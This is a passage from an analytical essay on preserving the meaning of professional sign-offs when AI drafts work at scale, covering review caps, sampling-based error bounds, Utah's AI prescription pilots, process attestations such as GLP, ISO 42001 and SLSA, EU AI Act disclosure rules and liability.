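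The institution also caps the total hours that reviewers spend in each period. Any work left when they reach the cap waits, and reviewers don't speed up to clear it. Submissions with ordinary scores, from people who have not used up their allowance, go straight into the queue. The rest require someone to spend time waiting first. In Naito's example, a person whose identity the institution has verified waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. A submission at eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait, and every further submission needs its own wait.

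Naito chose time over money because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would shut out most other people. Companies can still hire people to wait for them. If a submission is worth 10,000 to a company, an hour of someone's time costs 30, and the score is twice the threshold, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the company. Waiting would therefore deter mass submissions that are each worth little, but not valuable ones. Naito does not recommend adopting the scheme. He offers it as an example to show that an institution could meet all of his requirements at once, and he hopes someone will find a less burdensome way.

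He then compared the whole scheme with adding reviewers alone, using 100,000 random combinations of assumptions. In the median case, load exceeded capacity in year 8 under Flow-by-Flow and in year 5 with extra reviewers alone. The median gain was three years, but it depends heavily on how long the score keeps working before applicants learn to write around it. If the score's effect fades within about six years, Flow-by-Flow does better in fewer than half of the combinations. Naito thinks applicants with AI tools might learn to write around the score within one or two years, in which case it would contribute little.

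The simple limit on submissions holds up better. If it takes no money or staff from review, it never does worse than adding reviewers alone. If the time per item doesn't grow, it also keeps load within capacity for all 30 years of the simulation. But the assumed ranges are guesses, because no institution has tried the full scheme. It would also leave many people waiting. By year 10, half of all demand exceeds capacity in the median case, compared with 82% if the institution only adds reviewers.

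### The case against caps

The most obvious drawback of a cap is that less work gets done. If every anaesthesiologist who covers four operations covered only two, hospitals would need twice as many of them for the same number of operations. Burns and colleagues counted complications among patients who had surgery, so they could not measure harm to patients whose operations would be postponed under a stricter limit. Similarly, AI drafting might let engineers serve homeowners who now build without one. A cap could price those homeowners out again, even though a quickly checked calculation might be better for them than none.

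Caps also restrict access unevenly. Naito acknowledges that making people wait in person is hardest on those who are disabled, poor or far from an office. He also accepts that a per-person limit would be much harder to justify for courts, where people have a right to be heard, than for journals.

People adapt to whatever an institution counts. Naito describes how applicants responded when the European Patent Office raised the price of long claim lists in 2008: they filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge. A firm with 80,000 calculations could similarly meet a cap by hiring 100 engineers to seal 800 each. Each engineer would then have two hours per calculation, which would be a good result if they used the time, but the cap doesn't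 require them to.

The main weakness of caps as a way to protect a signature's meaning is that they give signers time to check the work but no reason to. A cap should help people like the patent examiners whom Frakes and Wasserman studied, who reviewed less carefully when they had fewer hours. It would have done much less at Pressler and Pressler, where a lawyer who spent four seconds on a complaint could have kept to a limit of 50 a day without spending any longer on each one.

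A cap can improve incentives in one situation. The engineer in the earlier illustration can lose her licence only once, and checking one more document stopped being worth $300 to her when she had about 1,200 others unread. A cap that kept the total below that number would always give her a selfish reason to read the next one. It would have to count every document that could still lead to the loss of her licence, including those from earlier years, and the threshold would depend on her error rate and the value of her licence.

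Caps can also protect the people who already hold licences. Limiting how much each engineer may seal raises the price of a seal, and practising engineers sit on the boards that would set the limit. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), a board made up mostly of practising dentists had told people without dental licences to stop offering teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court held that such a board is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. An engineering board that set a cap without that supervision could face the same challenge.

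Anyone defending a cap would therefore want evidence like that of Burns and colleagues, with error rates measured at different workloads. Such evidence is harder to get in engineering than in anaesthesia, because a patient's complications usually appear within 30 days, while a weak beam can hold for decades until the load on it increases.

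## Tiered review and sampling

Under tiered review, an organisation sorts its work by how much harm an error could cause and how uncertain it is that the draft is right. Someone fully reviews every item in the top tier. In the lower tiers, reviewers check only a random sample, and if they find errors in a category, they go back to reviewing all of it until they have dealt with the cause. Unlike a cap, tiered review lets the volume keep growing, while the signer spends her time on the items where a mistake would do the most damage.

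American laboratories that screen cervical smears already use a form of tiered review and sampling. A pathologist must look at every slide that a screener marks as abnormal. Staff must also screen at least 10% of the apparently normal cases a second time, choosing some at random and others from patients at higher risk of cancer.

Sorting items by risk helps when a few of them carry much of it. When the engineer fully reviewed a random 1% of her 80,000 calculations, she caught only 0.8% of the flaws. But perhaps 500 of the calculations, such as those for hospital roofs, account for half of the expected harm. She can review all 500 in 1,000 hours and, if she catches 80% of their flaws, prevent 40% of the expected harm. That leaves her 600 hours, enough to review a random 300 of the other 79,500.

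### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of the items in a tier are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all right is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 299, this is just under 5%. A clean sample of 299 would therefore be unusual if the error rate were 1% or more, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For other sample sizes, the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly

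3 / n

A reviewer needs 2,995 clean items to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000 for a rate below 1 in 100,000. Lijo's figure of 352 clean drafts comes from the same calculation.

The bound on the error rate depends on the number of items sampled and hardly at all on the number in the tier. A rule to sample a fixed percentage can therefore be too weak for a small operation. Five per cent of 1,000 items is 50, and if all 50 are clean, the error rate can be bounded at about 6%. Five per cent of 100,000 is 5,000, and if all of those are clean, the bound is 0.06%.

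The calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the items she reads. If her detection rate is d, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d), so a reviewer who catches only a fifth of errors can claim an error rate below 5%, rather than 1%, after finding none in 299 items. Planting known errors in the sample would help her estimate d. Even if she catches every error, finding one in 299 items raises the bound to about 1.6%, and she would need 473 items with no more than one error to bring it back to 1%.

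Even a bound of 1% may not be very reassuring. If all 300 of the calculations the engineer sampled are right, up to 795 of the 79,500 in that tier could still be wrong.

Sampling does worst with rare, severe errors. If a firm issues 10,000 documents a month and 10 of them contain a severe error, a random sample of 299 has only about a 26% chance of including any of the 10. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 documents, and on average they would still find fewer than three of the errors. If they kept sampling 299 a month, they would take nearly four months on average to find the first one, and by then the firm would have issued nearly 40 documents with severe errors.

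Someone who reads 3% of the documents can correct only about 3% of the errors. Sampling mainly measures how often an organisation is wrong, so it protects people only if the organisation acts on the results.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for companies that want to test AI. One is Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI system decides whether to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system may renew only drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances, and it may not start or change a treatment. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

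Utah has since approved a pilot in which an app made by Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels for the first time, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. Both pilots reduce review in stages:

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
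| Doctors check each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors check a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Upper bound on the error rate if the first two stages are clean | 0.24% | 0.6% |

The bounds in the last row are 3/1,250 and 3/500, counting one prescription per patient. Nolla's smaller numbers seem reasonable because the likely side effects of its eight drugs are redness, dryness and peeling.

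Other accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean far more checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to look at every renewal in that stage.

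In October 2026 doctors still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so all the results so far come from the first stage. Over five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

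A second doctor reviewed the disputed 9% and usually sided with the system. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But only the disputed renewals seem to have gone to a second doctor, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

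The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient failed to mention a recent hospital stay and the system didn't ask, the reviewer would see a file that looked complete and reassuring, much as the lawyer at Pressler and Pressler did. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses this problem and whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the licensing board, lists better health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

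About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. This is encouraging, but even 250 patients without a serious error would not rule out a serious-error rate of about 1.2%.

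The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, asked in April for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, arguing that a doctor still reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first stage, but it can't justify the third, when doctors will not see most renewals.

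The agreement also lacks clear rules for when review should tighten again. It lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no threshold for moving to the next stage and no number of errors that would bring back full review. The state can change or end the pilot at any time, so it could restore full review after a bad month. But officials would decide what counts as bad after seeing the results, when a company and its patients already depend on the service.

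In the third stage, most renewals would go out under the name of a doctor who had never looked at them. The state has agreed not to discipline a doctor who serves only as a renewal's "named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The name would not be a warrant to the patient, since the doctor would have examined nothing, or a reputational bond, since the doctor's licence would not be at stake. Patients would keep their legal claims against Doctronic, which has bought malpractice insurance for the system. Pharmacists, at least, would not be misled, because Doctronic must tell them that an AI system produced the renewal.

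### Debt claims and property surveys

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law. The SRA's announcement, *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, calls it the first purely AI-based firm to win authorisation. The firm's software guides businesses through the small claims court to recover unpaid debts, initially of up to £10,000 (Legal Futures, *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). Named solicitors are still accountable for the firm under the SRA's rules (Scottish Legal News, *England*).

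Garfield's founders reportedly planned to check every document at first and move to sampling later. If they move to sampling, the firm's solicitors will answer for claims that none of them has read. This is close to what the Hanna firm allegedly did, but Garfield's clients know they are hiring an AI-based firm. The people who receive its claims didn't choose it. American courts asked what a debtor would take a lawyer's signature to mean, and a debtor in England could just as easily assume that a solicitor had looked at the file.

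Starting with small debts sorts cases by consequence, since a wrong claim for £2,000 does limited and mostly reversible harm. But the firm was also considering housing disrepair claims, where a mistake might leave a family in a damp flat. A clean record on debt claims would be little evidence of reliability on housing claims.

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) is a standard that has bound members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) worldwide since March 2026. When AI output materially affects a surveying service, the surveyor must normally write down whether it is reliable enough to use, and why. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise that decision and accept responsibility for the output's use.

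The standard drops this requirement for automated or high-volume work, where it calls scrutinising each output "generally neither necessary nor proportionate". Firms must instead check random samples, or dip samples, at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output. RICS does not specify a sample size, an interval or an error rate at which a firm should stop. A firm that sampled 20 valuations a quarter could claim to comply, but even if it found no errors in a sample, the true error rate could be about 14%.

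The exemption also depends on volume rather than risk. A surveyor who uses AI for ten valuations must write ten decisions about reliability, while a firm that produces 10,000 may sample them, even if each supports a mortgage of the same size. The word "generally" leaves firms room to review all of their riskiest outputs, which would be sensible. To sort outputs by risk, they could reasonably start with the register they must already keep, which rates the likelihood and impact of the risks of using AI.

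### When the sorting is wrong

Whoever sorts the work has to judge its risk before anyone has reviewed it, and some of the worst errors make an item look safer than it is. In the earlier example, the designer forgot that an office would hold shelves of files. The same mistake that made the calculation dangerous would also put it in the tier for ordinary office floors. An AI system that sorts its own drafts would use the same wrong information.

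Such items are hard to find by sampling. If 100 high-consequence calculations end up among the engineer's 79,500 routine ones, her sample of 300 has about a 31% chance of including at least one. She might do better to sample the sorting separately. Checking an item's original instructions takes much less time than reviewing its calculation, so she could check many more items.

The American College of Physicians made a similar objection to the Utah pilot, arguing that renewals are often more complex than they appear and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic's original drug list supports the point. It includes melatonin and vitamin D as well as apixaban, a blood thinner whose proper dose depends partly on kidney function. A mistake with apixaban can cause serious bleeding. Yet the agreement sets the same sampling rate for every drug, and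 a random sample will consist mostly of the drugs patients request most often. HealthDay reports that the state has since removed two drugs from the list. The state could also keep blood thinners under full review while sampling the vitamins.

People have reasons to get their work into a lower tier, too. A firm saves money on every item it classes as routine, and applicants may learn what to write, as Naito feared with his own cost score. In Utah, outside testers who tried to fool Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses. The state thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. But a sample of renewals from honest patients can't show how the system will perform once a trick for getting a particular drug spreads online.

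### Clusters and model updates

Errors from one AI system often share a cause, so a low overall error rate can hide a small group of cases in which nearly everything is wrong. If the engineer's software mishandles one type of clay, which occurs in 40 of the 79,500 routine calculations, and gets all 40 wrong, the overall error rate is only 0.05%. Her sample has about a 14% chance of including one of the 40. She would probably find no errors and correctly report that fewer than 1% of the calculations are wrong, which would mislead the 40 owners whose houses stand on that clay.

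If the sample includes one of the 40, though, she can search for the same soil and review the others in about 80 hours. A firm that corrects only the sampled item misses most of what it could have learned from the sample.

Returning a whole category to full review is much harder. A firm that issues 10,000 documents a month would need 20,000 hours a month at two hours per document, and it presumably chose sampling because it didn't have those hours. It would have to stop issuing the documents or find a reason not to count the error. A strict trigger makes the second option tempting. If one severe error in a monthly sample of 299 is enough to trigger full review, a category in which only 0.1% of documents have such an error will trigger it in about 26% of months. A firm could choose a more tolerant trigger, but before it sees the results, it should set that trigger and decide what it will stop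 doing if the trigger is met.

A clean sample is also evidence only about the system that produced it, so if the vendor changes the model, the count of 299 clean items should start again unless there is good reason to think the change didn't matter. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals its doctors thought overly cautious. That may well be better for patients, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version, and there is no record yet for the renewals that a tuned system would newly approve. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that vendors may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original tool received, TechTarget reports.

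Spreading the sample over time limits the damage from a bad update. If an update at the start of a month raises the error rate from 0.1% to 5%, reviewers who check 299 documents at the end of the month will almost certainly notice, but about 500 flawed documents will have gone out by then. If they instead check ten documents from each day's output, which is the same amount of work, they will find the first error after two or three days on average, when about 40 flawed documents have gone out. Doctronic's monthly review in the third stage would be closer to the end-of-month check.

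### What a signer can say about an unread item

If the engineer finds no errors in her 300 sampled calculations, she can honestly say that she reviewed those 300 and found them sound. She can identify the category of any of the 79,200 she didn't read and the software version that produced it, and say that she found no errors in a random sample of 300 from that category. She can also accept responsibility for that calculation, but she can't say she checked it.

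A seal backed by a sampled review is more useful to an owner than an ordinary seal on a drawing that nobody has read, because the sample puts a limit on the error rate. But the sample is evidence about the category as a whole. A routine calculation is just as likely to be right whether or not the engineer signs it, so her signature on it adds only her professional standing and liability.

The owner also has to be able to tell the two kinds of signature apart. Tiered review makes this easy, because the firm knows which items someone read and could mark them differently. Surveyors could do this under the RICS standard, but American engineers probably could not, because an engineer who seals a document claims responsible charge of that particular document, and finding no errors in a sample of other people's beams does not give the engineer control over the beam in that document.

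## Narrower attestations and attesting to process

An engineer who seals 80,000 calculations after reading a few hundred of them claims more than she knows. If she can't read more, she could make a narrower attestation, stating which part of the work she vouches for or what she did to check it, and let the reader decide about the rest.

Suppose an AI system drafts a 40-page report advising a town to raise its flood wall by 60 centimetres. The report uses 120 published figures, a calculation of future flood levels and a cost estimate. An engineer could sign any of these statements about it:

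| What she attests to | Sample wording | What she must have done |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report | "The figures, calculations and recommendation in this report are correct." | Checked everything the recommendation depends on |
| Some parts | "I recalculated the flood levels in chapter 3, and they are correct. I did not check the costs in chapter 4." | Fully reviewed chapter 3 |
| No sign of trouble | "I read the report and questioned the people who prepared it. Nothing came to my attention that suggests it is seriously wrong." | Looked for warning signs |
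| Agreed procedures | "As the town asked, I compared all 120 figures with their sources. 117 matched, and I list the other three below. I give no opinion on the report." | Made the 120 comparisons |
| The system | "Our firm produced and checked this report under its AI review procedure, which an outside auditor examined in March." | Confirmed that the firm followed the procedure |

A content attestation is a statement that the work itself is correct or meets a standard. A process attestation, as in the last two rows, is a statement only that people followed a named procedure in producing or checking the work.

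Claims lower in the table are narrower, but they don't necessarily take less work to support. Comparing 120 figures with their sources might take two days, while reading the report and asking a few questions might take one. A process attestation can also be true of a bad report. For example, all 120 figures could match their sources in a report that uses the wrong flood map.

### What accountants already sign

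For the middle of this scale, accountants use the standard wording "nothing has come to our attention". It expresses limited assurance, which they give after asking questions and analysing the figures, with less testing than in an audit. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, notes that limited assurance may not be enough for complex businesses such as banks and insurers. The EU has introduced a requirement for limited assurance on companies' sustainability reports, according to the accountancy firm MHA.

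A reviewer who doesn't look for problems can truthfully sign a statement that nothing came to her attention. A reviewer who catches 80% of seriously flawed reports and one who catches 20% can both sign it truthfully, although the first reviewer's signature is much stronger evidence. The statement is useful only if the signer also says what she did to check the report, or if her profession sets a minimum standard for review.

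In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant and the client agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the facts. The rules are in *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. Different accountants who follow the same steps should get equivalent results. The standard suggests verbs such as "compare", "recalculate" and "observe", and warns against phrases like "we certify" that could suggest an opinion. The report must state that further procedures might have brought other matters to light.

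The accountant can't draw a conclusion from even good results. According to AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, she can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient because she hasn't based the steps on an assessment of where errors are likely and how much they would matter.

This kind of statement suits AI-drafted work rather well, and it is harder to fake than a general approval. If the engineer says that 117 of 120 figures matched, anyone can repeat the comparison, so she is more likely to be caught if she skipped it.

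The danger of a narrower attestation is that it moves risk onto the party relying on it. Under the US standard, PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the parties who will use the report take responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient, because they know their own needs best. That is fair if they chose the procedures. But the international standard requires only the party that hires the accountant to accept that the procedures are appropriate, and that party can be the firm whose work the accountant is testing. The report also no longer has to state that it is only for those who agreed to the procedures, according to Forvis Mazars' *The new agreed upon procedure standard* (2022).

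The consultancy that produced the flood report could therefore pay for 120 comparisons, leave the flood map out of them, and show the town an impressive list of checks. The accountant must refuse if she knows the procedures are inappropriate for their purpose, for instance because the client picked them to bias readers, but she may not know enough about floods to notice.

### Vouching for a system

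The value of a process attestation depends on what someone certifies, who certifies it, and which records they use. One of the oldest examples comes from toxicology. In the 1970s, US inspectors found invented and missing data at a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, and regulators responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's version, a pesticide study must come with a statement signed by the applicant, the study's sponsor and the study director, who is the scientist in charge. They can state that the study followed the rules or describe in detail where it did not. An applicant that neither sponsored nor conducted the study can state that it doesn't know whether the study followed them. The option to list departures is valuable because it lets people report an imperfect study truthfully and still submit it.

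A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work and signs a separate statement with the dates of its inspections. It also compares the final report with the raw data, which the laboratory must keep so that government inspectors can later reconstruct what happened. If a laboratory repeats the same procedure very often, the OECD, whose GLP principles many countries follow, lets quality assurance staff inspect the procedure at random times instead of inspecting each study.

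ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to how an organisation manages AI, not to any single piece of work. The organisation must set a policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and fix any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. A certification body, usually a private company, interviews staff and examines a sample of records before it issues a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and covers only the activities named in its scope.

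The auditor might study how a consultancy decides which AI drafts need review, but never open a flood report. The rules for certification bodies account for this limit by forbidding a certified company to put the certification mark on its products, where customers might think the product itself was certified. The consultancy shouldn't print the mark on the cover of the flood report either.

Software developers can attest to the process behind every file, because software generates the attestations automatically. A build is the automated step that turns source code into the program people install. In an attack discovered in December 2020, intruders inserted a back door into a SolarWinds network-management product during its build. SolarWinds signed the program as usual, so customers received a genuine signature on a compromised file. In 2021 Google proposed a framework, Supply-chain Levels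 for Software Artifacts (SLSA), to make such tampering harder.

At SLSA's second level, the service that runs the build creates and signs a provenance record. The record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished file and identifies the build service and, typically, the source code. At the third level, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the developers' build steps, so that someone who controls those steps can't easily forge the record. Before installing the file, a customer's software can recompute the fingerprint, check the signature, and confirm that the source and build service are as expected.

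If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint no longer matches. A similar check at the court's filing desk could have stopped the uncorrected brief in the Florida case, because its fingerprint wouldn't have matched the version the lawyer had approved. But a provenance record can't show whether the source code is any good. If a trusted developer writes a security hole into it, the build service will still produce a valid record for the program.

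### One examination, many outputs

Fully reviewing the engineer's 80,000 calculations would take 160,000 hours. An auditor who examines her firm's system for 400 hours spends the equivalent of 18 seconds per calculation. If the firm doubles its output, a full review takes twice as long, but the audit takes about the same time. Process attestation can therefore keep up with AI drafting when content attestation can't. The audit remains valid only while the system stays the same and people keep following it.

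Attesting to process also provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose that half of all engineering firms have good systems, with errors in 1% of their finished calculations, and the other half have poor systems, with errors in 10%. If every firm produces the same amount, a client who knows nothing else should expect an error rate of 5.5%. If auditors certify 90% of the good systems and 30% of the poor ones, three quarters of the certified firms are good, and a client of a certified firm should expect an error rate of 3.25%. If the auditors certify every firm that pays, the certificate is worthless as evidence.

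The certificate can be informative, but it applies equally to every calculation the firm produces, so an owner can't use it to find out whether her own beam was miscalculated. If the auditor misjudges the system, the mistake affects all 80,000 owners, whereas an engineer who misreads one calculation usually harms only one owner.

### AI-written text in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling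 for small firms.

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July on what counts as review. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy do not count. A website that has one AI system write articles and another edit them can't claim the exemption if a person only corrects the grammar at the end.

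Someone must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out easily who that is. If an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. This rule follows the same principle as SLSA's fingerprint, but no technical mechanism enforces it.

The flood report would fall under Article 50 if the town published it to inform residents, but not if it stayed between the consultancy and its client. The European Commission expressly excludes a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client on complying with regulations. Many documents that professionals sign are therefore outside the rule.

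The weakest point is the evidence that someone did the review. Under a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June, organisations without existing editorial procedures should write a policy, name whoever is responsible and describe the staff and measures they devote to review, but they do not have to document individual reviews. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the Commission and the European AI Board accept that organisations can demonstrate compliance by following the code.

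The law thus requires a review of each text, but an organisation can support its claim of review with documents about its general procedures. Following the code is not conclusive proof, and an authority could still investigate, but it might find no log like the one that showed the four-second review in Bock's case. The code's approach therefore makes a false claim of review hard to disprove. The approach is understandable, since a small charity can't keep a file on every web page and newspapers have good reasons to keep their editing private.

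Readers of an exempt text see no label, so they can't tell whether a person wrote it, a person carefully reviewed an AI draft, or the publisher is breaking the rule. The label also isn't a judgement of quality. According to the code, its purpose is to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness.

Publishers nevertheless have a reason to avoid the label. In a 2024 experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The exemption therefore gives publishers an incentive to review AI-generated text, or to pretend they have.

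### When the records are in order and the work is bad

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed the manufacturer's quality system. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland inspected the premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never looked at the manufacturer's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have revealed the wrong silicone. The court held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine business records or test devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The inspectors could have reported honestly what they saw on every visit, and hundreds of thousands of women still received the implants.

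That was fraud, but an honest laboratory can follow every rule and still do poor science. In 2009 John Peterson Myers and colleagues criticised US and European regulators for relying on two industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Both studies complied with GLP, but Myers and colleagues argued that the designs were insensitive and that one study used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen, the hormone bisphenol A imitates. Rochelle Tyl, who led both studies, defended them. Whoever was right, a GLP statement could not have settled the argument, because it covers how faithfully a laboratory carried out and recorded a study, not whether the study was a good test of the chemical.

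Better records can reduce this problem but not remove it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants write down their own estimate before seeing an AI system's, compare its claims with their sources, and record why they accepted or rejected its advice. An inspector could learn much more from that than from a login time. But they acknowledge that mandatory checks can become a formality and that an auditable process can still produce poor judgements. They also searched three banks' annual reports for 18 figures and found the intended page among the top three results every time, but stress that finding the page is not the same as verifying the figure. A log entry reading "source found" could easily leave unclear whether anyone had checked the figure itself.

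### Whether readers notice the limits

A narrow claim protects readers only if they notice how narrow it is. Researchers use the term expectation gap for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. In 2012, Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott tested whether explaining the auditor's responsibilities closes this gap. They gave German auditors, financial analysts and students a summary of a company's accounts, with either a full audit report that included the explanation or the auditor's opinion alone. Auditors and the other readers disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities with either version, and the explanation did not narrow the gap.

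One reason may be that many people never read the explanations. In focus groups that Glen Gray and colleagues described in 2011, people who use company accounts tended to check whether the auditor had approved them and which firm had signed, and to skip the rest.

Readers do notice some limits, though. Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart found in 2009 that people had more confidence in a sustainability report with reasonable assurance, the higher level, than in one with limited assurance, at least when a leading accounting firm provided the assurance. In user tests of the EU's AI label, versions with a plain word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear, according to the code of practice. This suggests that the engineer should state the limit in the title of her statement, for example "Flood levels checked, costs not checked", and use a different seal for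 each kind of review.

Clearer wording can solve only part of the problem, because the public is sometimes right to expect more. In a New Zealand survey that Brenda Porter published in 1993, about a third of the expectation gap came from demands that no auditor could reasonably meet. Half came from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that existing standards did not require, and clearer wording would not add those duties.

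The best argument for narrow claims is that a reader can act on them. If the town knows that nobody has checked the costs, it can hire someone to do so, and the two attestations together cover more than either does alone. Two seals from engineers who read nothing would add nothing to each other, and they might persuade the town that it needed no further check. Pressler and Pressler could also have avoided the claim that made its complaint against Bock misleading by stating that software had screened the case and that a lawyer had only glanced at it. Bock would then have had a better idea of whether to contest it. (The firm would have lost some of the pressure that a lawyer's signature puts on a debtor, which is presumably why collectors don't write such things.)

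However, a set of narrow claims can leave out something that nobody has attested to. In the example of the office with shelves of files, one engineer could have attested to the beam calculation, another to the drawings and a third to the review procedure. All three statements could be true and the floor could still be too weak, because nobody attested that the design suited what the client wanted. Narrow claims are still better than a broad one that is false, but the people who use the floor also need someone to check that the parts fit together and attest that they do.

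## Liability and insurance as a substitute for personal vouching

An owner who can't find anyone to attest that a floor is strong enough might settle for someone who will pay if it isn't. In theory, the owner would lose little, because an engineer who must pay for a collapse has a reason to prevent it. Lijo's worker checked too rarely when other people bore most of the loss from a missed error. If she had to compensate them, she would check whenever checking saved more time than it took, and nobody would need to cap her output or tell her how long to spend checking.

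But liability, like the threat to the signer's licence, weakens when victims can't trace the harm to her document. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts could correct for this by multiplying the damages. If victims trace only one failure in ten, courts would award ten times the harm in the cases that reach them. That would work only if the signer could afford the multiplied damages, and many signers couldn't afford to pay even for the original harm.

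### When the signer can't pay

Shavell had already analysed that difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People are judgment-proof if they lack the assets to pay for the harm they may cause. They have too little reason to be careful, because they ignore any loss beyond what they own.

For example, suppose that spending $300 to check a design would halve the chance of a $20 million collapse, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The check prevents $2,000 of expected harm, so the engineer should make it. But if she owns only $1 million, that is the most she can lose, and the check saves her only $100 on average. She would have to own $3 million before the check was worth $300 to her.

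That calculation assumes strict liability, under which she pays for a collapse however careful she was. Professionals are usually liable only for negligence, so an engineer who makes the check would owe nothing even if the floor fell. Checking then removes all of her expected payments instead of half, and $1.5 million of assets is enough to make it worthwhile. Shavell showed that a negligence rule generally keeps people careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, though not at every level. A negligence rule requires a court to find out whether she made the check.

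People with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses their victims would otherwise bear. Governments and professional regulators therefore often make insurance compulsory. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the same reasoning to developers of the most advanced AI models. It proposes capping their liability for catastrophes, as many countries do for nuclear operators, but setting the cap well above what the developers could pay themselves and requiring them to carry insurance.

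### Whether the expert or the AI firm should pay

When an AI system makes a mistake, a court could place liability on the expert who relied on it or on the firm that built it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) modelled this choice in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*.

In their model, an expert chooses between a safe action that earns her nothing and a risky one that earns her V. With probability q, conditions are bad, and if she then takes the risky action, it does harm H to someone else and she loses d in reputation. An AI system gives her an answer about whether conditions are good. With probability ρ, the answer is based on sound information and is right. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + ρ) / 2. She can check the answer at a cost of k, and the check exposes an unsound answer with probability m. The AI firm can spend money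 to raise ρ above a publicly known starting level, but she can't see whether it has.

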